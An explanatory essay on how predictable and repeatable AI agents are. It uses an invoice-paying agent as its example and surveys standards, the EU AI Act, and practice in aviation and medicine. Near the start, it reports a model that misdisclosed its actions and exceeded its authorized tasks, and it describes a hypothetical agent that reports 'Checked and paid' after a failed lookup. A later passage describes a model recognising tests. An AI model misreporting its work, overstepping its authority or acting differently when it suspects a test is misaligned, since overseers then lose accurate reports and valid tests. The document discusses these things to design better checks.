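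OpenAI had already shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, partly because in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It also tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without asking for further instructions.

Suppose the accounts system fails to return the purchase order for the €4,800 invoice. The agent finds an old email that mentions a price, pays the invoice, and reports "Checked and paid". A clerk who reads only the report would assume that the agent had compared the invoice with the order, but the record shows that the lookup failed. The harness can use the record to refuse payment unless the run includes a successful lookup of the right order, whatever the agent reports.

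### Its internal activity

Researchers can also examine the numbers that a model computes before it answers. Much of this work concerns neurons, the model's smallest computing units, each responding more strongly to some inputs than to others. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, although many researchers have thought that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts, which would make its activity hard to interpret.

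If this holds widely, it should become easier to see which concepts a model is using, but that wouldn't be enough to predict what the model will do. A neuron that responds to delivery charges might be active when the agent reads the €4,800 invoice, which would show that the model had registered the charge. But the neuron would be just as active whether the agent then counted the charge or left it out. A company that rents a closed model also can't see its neurons.

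None of these four kinds of evidence can yet reliably predict which action an agent will take on a particular new invoice. Confidence ratings give only rough odds of success, and reasoning appears while the agent is already deciding. The logits give the exact probability of the next token, but only after the agent has written everything before it. The dependable way to predict an action is still to do a trial run on an identical, deterministic copy of the agent.

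Even that prediction could fail if the copy looks different to the model. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested, according to passages from OpenAI's system card quoted by thezvi. An agent that finds a supplier called "Test Ltd" and a bank balance of exactly €1,000,000 might take more care than it would with real money. Suspecting a test may make little difference to how an agent reads a delivery charge, but a company can't assume this. It should make its test accounts as realistic as possible and compare the error rate in tests with that in a random sample of real payments.

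## What technical standards and laws require

Auditors, customers and regulators may ask whether an agent meets a recognised standard. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the definitions and scopes of the main AI standards require a system to take the same action whenever it receives the same input. They require suitable accuracy, records and a way for people to intervene, but whoever builds or uses the system mostly sets the numerical targets. Aviation and some other older fields have stricter rules, but their methods depend on reading and analysing a program's logic, which isn't yet possible for a language model.

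### Four standards for AI systems

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish many of the international standards on AI. In these standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Requirements and recommendations alike are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) sets out a vocabulary for the quality of AI systems, and ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) covers ways to take control of a system. In 2025, ISO/IEC put TS 42119-2, a document on testing, to a final vote. In Europe, CEN's prEN 18229-1 (May 2026) is a draft standard on logging.

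| Document | What it does | Number for repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| 25059, quality | Defines terms | None |
| TS 8200, control | Mostly gives guidance | Leaves the tolerance to the business |
| TS 42119-2, testing | Requires and recommends | Ties the choice of tests to the risks |
| prEN 18229-1, logging | Requires automatic records | None, since it covers records |

ISO/IEC 25059 helps a company word its requirements but doesn't set them. For example, it defines functional correctness as the degree to which a system gives correct results "with the needed degree of precision", and the company decides what precision it needs. It defines robustness as the degree to which a system can keep its level of correctness under any circumstances. If an agent processes the same invoices in several layouts and gets the same number right in each, it could count as robust under this definition even if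 it gets different invoices right each time.

The 2023 text says that conventional algorithms usually give the same result for the same inputs, while AI systems can give different results because they continue to learn. This explanation is incomplete, because the model that gave 80 different answers about Richard Feynman wasn't learning between requests. ISO's page for the next edition describes the problem better by treating varying outputs and changes over time separately.

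The draft edition of ISO/IEC 25059 (in Europe, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*) lists 46 product qualities in nine groups. It does not list predictability, repeatability or determinism, although its introduction mentions the "unpredictable nature of AI systems" and another ISO/IEC standard includes predictability in trustworthiness. Voting on the draft closed in March 2026. ISO is also revising the companion document that contains the quality measures, and a measure of agreement between runs would fit there.

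TS 8200 proposes control as a way to handle behaviour that people can't fully predict. A system is controllable if it can show its state to a controller (a person or another system) and carry out the controller's instructions. For the invoice agent, the harness would have to show whether a payment is proposed, sent or confirmed, and obey an instruction to cancel it. The specification classes every uncertain state as unsafe, which would include a €4,510 transfer whose confirmation never arrived.

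The closest concept to repeatability in TS 8200 is a stable state, in which a system's parameters and observable characteristics stay the same for a specified period. A note to the definition allows a tolerance "based on business requirements", so a company could use the term correctly with a tolerance of zero or 10%.

TS 42119-2 applies existing software testing standards to AI. Testers identify the risks and then choose tests for those risks. If a company doesn't list paying a different amount on a second run as a risk, it may never test for it. TS 42119-8, in the same series, covers the assessment of generative AI systems that turn text prompts into text. This fits the model inside an invoice agent more closely, but an agent also needs tests of how it uses its tools.

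### European standards still in draft

European standards matter more in law. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the AI Act requirements the standard covers. The European Commission requested these standards in May 2023. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard was out, on quality management.

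To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the formal vote on a draft standard if the earlier consultation goes well. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they then leave comments from the consultation for the next version. The first published version may therefore lack a measure of repeatability even if someone pointed out the omission during the consultation.

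The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy, robustness, logging and human oversight among the areas for which it wants standards. Repeatability has no standard of its own, so it fits best under accuracy. But according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry, the German standards institute began its project on the accuracy part only on 4 August 2026, 16 months before the first high-risk rules apply. The part on human oversight is further along, with a draft from September listed in DIN (2026).

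The logging draft is more specific. It requires systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life cycle. It defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct a "sufficient account" of how the system was working. The account must let an authority or the provider verify that the system was the version placed on the market and that it stayed within its intended purpose. A good record can meet this definition even if nobody can run the agent again.

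In this draft, an event includes an expected change that doesn't happen. A failed lookup of the purchase order would qualify, but a log of only successful calls would not record it. The provider decides how much traceability the system needs by examining what could go wrong. If a possible harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and its cause.

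ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging, is meant to work alongside the European one. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the international standard reached the final draft stage in spring 2026.

### Consistent performance under the AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 comes closest to a rule on repeatability. It requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle" (European Commission, *Article 15*).

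The words "in those respects" mean that the duty is to maintain a level of accuracy, not to repeat each action. For example, a bank's agent that handled 95% of loan applications correctly every month would have perfectly consistent monthly accuracy, even if it approved an application in the morning and refused an identical one in the afternoon.

A rejected applicant could argue that an agent that gives different answers to identical applications isn't accurate or robust enough under the EU AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to withstand errors and inconsistencies. A court might agree, but the Act sets no limit on how often those answers may differ. Recital 74 of the Act ties the appropriate level of accuracy and robustness to the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. If deterministic model servers became common, a provider might therefore find it harder to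 defend avoidable variation.

Providers must declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. A bank could ask the provider to include repeated runs in those metrics.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose or another law requires it. Six months would be too short if an auditor asked about a decision a year later.

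Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it automatically, override its output and stop it. The Act doesn't specify what share of errors they must catch. A clerk who approves 10,000 decisions might have all these powers and still miss 30% of the rare mistakes.

These duties were due to apply in August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Late standards were one reason for the delay, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates hold whether or not the standards are ready.

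### Which document-handling agents are high-risk

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its purpose. Annex III doesn't list paying a company's suppliers, so these rules normally wouldn't cover the invoice agent, however large the payments. They would cover some other agents that read documents.

| What the agent does | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Pays suppliers' invoices | Not high-risk |
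| Refunds an online shop's customers | Not high-risk |
| Ranks job applications | High-risk |
| Assesses a person's creditworthiness from a loan application | High-risk |
| Prices life insurance from an applicant's medical file | High-risk |
| Sorts loan applications by type for a clerk | Possibly exempt |

The last row depends on one of the four exemptions that Addleshaw Goddard list, which covers systems that do only a "narrow procedural task". The Act's examples of such tasks include turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents and detecting duplicate applications. A provider can't use the exemption if the system profiles people.

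The Commission consulted on draft guidelines for these classifications in May and June 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, under the draft a system keeps its status even if a person approves each decision, because the approval doesn't change what the system is for. Splitting the system into parts doesn't change its status either, if the parts together materially influence a decision about someone. A converter that only turns loan applications into structured records might be exempt by itself, but would count as part of a high-risk system if it fed an agent that judged the applicants.

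High-risk systems already in use before the new dates come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although separate rules apply to systems for public authorities. Providers may retire a model little more than a year after its release, and a company whose agent runs on a rented model would then have to replace it. It isn't clear whether that would count as a significant change in design, so an agent installed in 2027 may not stay outside the rules for long.

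One duty under the Act may still apply to the invoice agent. Since August 2026, the Act has required that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. If the agent emails a supplier's staff about a held invoice, it should probably say that it is an AI.

### US frameworks and guidance for banks

US standards for AI are mostly voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a risk management framework that lists the traits of trustworthy AI, including validity, reliability, safety, security, accountability and explainability. The framework doesn't specify how often repeated runs must agree. OIML's *International Standards on AI* notes that NIST added a profile for generative AI in 2024 and published a concept note in April 2026 for another on critical infrastructure. NIST also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February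 2026, which focuses mainly on security, identity and how agents work together.

Banks have had more detailed guidance on models. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told them to check that each model's design is sound, to monitor it in use and to compare its outputs with actual outcomes. The guidance defined a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. A system that decides whether to pay or hold an invoice doesn't fit that definition well.

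The three activities still make sense for an agent, but the first is much harder. A reviewer can examine the formula in a credit model and question its assumptions, while the reasons for a language model's choice are spread over billions of numbers. A company therefore has to rely more on monitoring and checking outcomes.

### What determinism does in aviation

In older safety fields, determinism makes a successful test evidence of how a system will behave the next time it is used. For example, DO-178B, the 1992 edition of aviation's guidance for airborne software, allowed developers to replace a manual check with a software tool only if the tool was deterministic, meaning that it gave the same output for the same input in the same environment.

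The aviation approach relies on readable code as well as determinism, so it does not carry over to language models just because a company can now run one deterministically. Developers of flight software trace each requirement to the lines that implement it and test the branches in those lines. The payment program shown earlier compares the amount with a ceiling of €4,725, so a tester can try €4,725.00 and €4,725.01. If the program pays the first and holds the second, and the code contains no other condition on the amount, the tester knows how it will treat every other amount.

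A language model has no such line to inspect. A deterministic agent that correctly pays an invoice for €4,725.00 will take the same action on an identical invoice, but it might not on one for €4,724.99.

### Random and systematic failures

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns, distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures. Hardware parts wear out at unpredictable times, so engineers estimate a failure rate. Software faults are systematic because the same conditions trigger them each time, so the standard controls software mainly by prescribing how people develop and check it.

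Agents don't fit this division. A model's weights don't wear out, but random sampling and rounding can make the model fail in one run and succeed in the next. A deterministic server removes this randomness and leaves only systematic faults, but the standard's methods for preventing those faults assume that people designed the program's logic.

The standard has four safety integrity levels. At the highest, SIL 4, a safety function that acts only when needed must fail dangerously in fewer than one in 10,000 cases. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this through testing alone would take about 30,000 independent runs without a failure. Rabanser and colleagues give the limit as one in 100,000, which is the strict end of the range for SIL 4.

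Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's goal of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Testing alone can't show this in practice, because it would take three billion hours without such an error, or about 342,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers instead combine tests with design analysis, duplicate parts and known failure rates. A company that can't analyse its agent's model shouldn't claim error rates much lower than its tests can support.

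Some other rules from these fields are easier to apply to AI agents. For example, the US nuclear regulator sets mandatory response times for reactor computers. A payment harness could similarly hold any invoice that the agent hasn't decided on within ten minutes.

Standards bodies are working to close the gap between these methods and AI. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards authorities, shows that the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series on functional safety and AI systems was still under development in July 2026.

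### The "locked" algorithm in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came closest to defining determinism for AI. In a 2019 discussion paper, the agency called an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result each time it receives the same input and doesn't change with use. Most of the AI devices the FDA had authorised by then were locked. The definition helps a regulator because a locked device will behave the same way when doctors use it as it did when the FDA reviewed it.

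The definition combines two properties, and a language model can have one without the other. A pinned model doesn't change with use, but it gives the same result each time only if the server is deterministic and any random sampling uses a fixed seed.

Locking a device also prevents improvements, so the FDA now accepts plans for changes. The manufacturer describes in advance what it may change, how it will test each change and what result the test must reach. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. An accounts department could similarly decide how to test a new model version before the provider announces it.

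### How often people disagree

People aren't always consistent either, so a company can compare its agent's consistency with theirs. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes a test at an insurance company in which underwriters, who set the price of insurance, worked separately on the same files. For each pair of underwriters, the researchers divided the difference between their prices by the average. The median result was 55%, while executives had typically expected about 10%. For claims adjusters, who estimate the cost of claims, the median was 43%.

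A difference of 55% means that if one underwriter asks for $9,500, another might ask for $16,700. An agent that varied much less could still be a great improvement.

The comparison is limited because the test measured reproducibility across different underwriters, not whether one underwriter would repeat a price. The underwriters also had to use judgement because no rule gave them the answer. A clerk who applies a 5% ceiling should disagree with colleagues much less often, so human disagreement over insurance doesn't excuse an agent that gets the ceiling wrong.

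A company can instead measure how often its own clerks disagree. Suppose two clerks separately decide on the same 200 invoices and disagree on six, or 3%. If two runs of the agent disagree on only 1% of those invoices, the agent is more consistent than the clerks. But an agent that makes the same mistakes every time would show no disagreement between runs, so the company also has to check the decisions against its policy.

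### What level to demand

The right level of accuracy depends on the consequences of a mistake. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 invoices a month and wrongly holds 1% of them. If each takes two minutes to release, a clerk spends a little over three hours a month releasing them. If the agent instead overpays 1% of the invoices by €300 each, the company loses €30,000 a month unless it recovers the money. It therefore makes sense to set a much stricter limit on wrong payments than on unnecessary holds.

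The requirement should cover what the harness would send to the bank, because a difference there costs money. If it covered only the decision, it would allow a payment of €5,410 for a €4,510 invoice. Requiring identical text would slow the system and prevent few wrong payments. The requirement should apply to the agent and the harness together, since the harness may correct or block the model's request.

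### A requirement for the invoice agent

A company could put the following requirement into a contract with its supplier or into its own procedures.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| System | The company records the versions of the model, instructions, tools, harness, document converter and payment policy. |
| Conditions | Testers use a copy of the accounts and reset it before every run. They keep the settings used for real payments but change any random seed between runs, and switch off stored decisions. They spread the runs over a week, by day and by night. |
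| Invoices | Testers choose 600 invoices at random from the past year and add ten that are large or close to a limit. Two clerks agree on the correct action for each one beforehand. |
| Comparison | The decision to pay or hold must match. For payments, the bank account, amount, currency, date and invoice number must also match. Notes may vary in wording and lookups in order, but the agent must find the purchase order before it pays. |
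| Runs | The agent handles each of the 600 invoices five times and each of the ten 300 times. Testers exclude no runs. If a run ends without a decision and the test bank received no payment, it counts as a hold. |
| Limits | No run makes a wrong payment. The agent unnecessarily holds at most six of the 600 invoices in one or more runs. |
| Failure | The agent stops paying by itself, and a clerk approves every payment. The company finds the cause, corrects it and repeats the test with 600 new invoices. |
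| Repetition | The company repeats the test every three months and before it uses a new version of any part. |

If none of the 600 invoices leads to a wrong payment, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of similar invoices would do so within five runs. The 3,000 runs don't justify the stricter limit of 0.1%, because the five runs on each invoice aren't independent. Similarly, if there are no more than six unnecessary holds, the company can be 95% confident that their true share is below 2%.

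If the agent wrongly pays a particular invoice 10% of the time, five runs have only a 41% chance of including the mistake. The ten most sensitive invoices therefore get 300 runs each, which is enough to show that the agent wrongly pays each one less than about 1% of the time.

The test will sometimes fail a good agent. If one invoice in 2,000 leads to a wrong payment within five runs, the agent has a 26% chance of failing on the 600 invoices. The company could use more invoices and allow a few errors, but the clerks would then have to agree on the correct action for more invoices.

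Repeating a failed test until the agent passes would defeat the test's purpose. An agent with a true wrong-payment rate of 0.5% has about a 5% chance of meeting the limit in one test of 600 invoices, but a 40% chance of meeting it at least once in ten tests. The company should therefore repeat the test only after it has found and corrected a cause of the failure, and it should record every attempt.

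Having the clerks write down their answers may be as useful as running the agent. Before the finance director ruled on delivery charges, two clerks could easily have disagreed about the €4,800 invoice, and their disagreement would have shown the company the gap in its policy before the agent ran. Now both clerks should write "hold", and an agent that leaves out the charge will fail on its first run.

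A provider can also change its servers or redirect requests to another model between two quarterly tests. The company could rerun 20 of the invoices every night and compare the agent's actions with the expected ones. If a wrong payment turns up in these runs or in the clerks' review of real payments, the agent should stop paying by itself until the company has found the cause, just as it would after a failed test.
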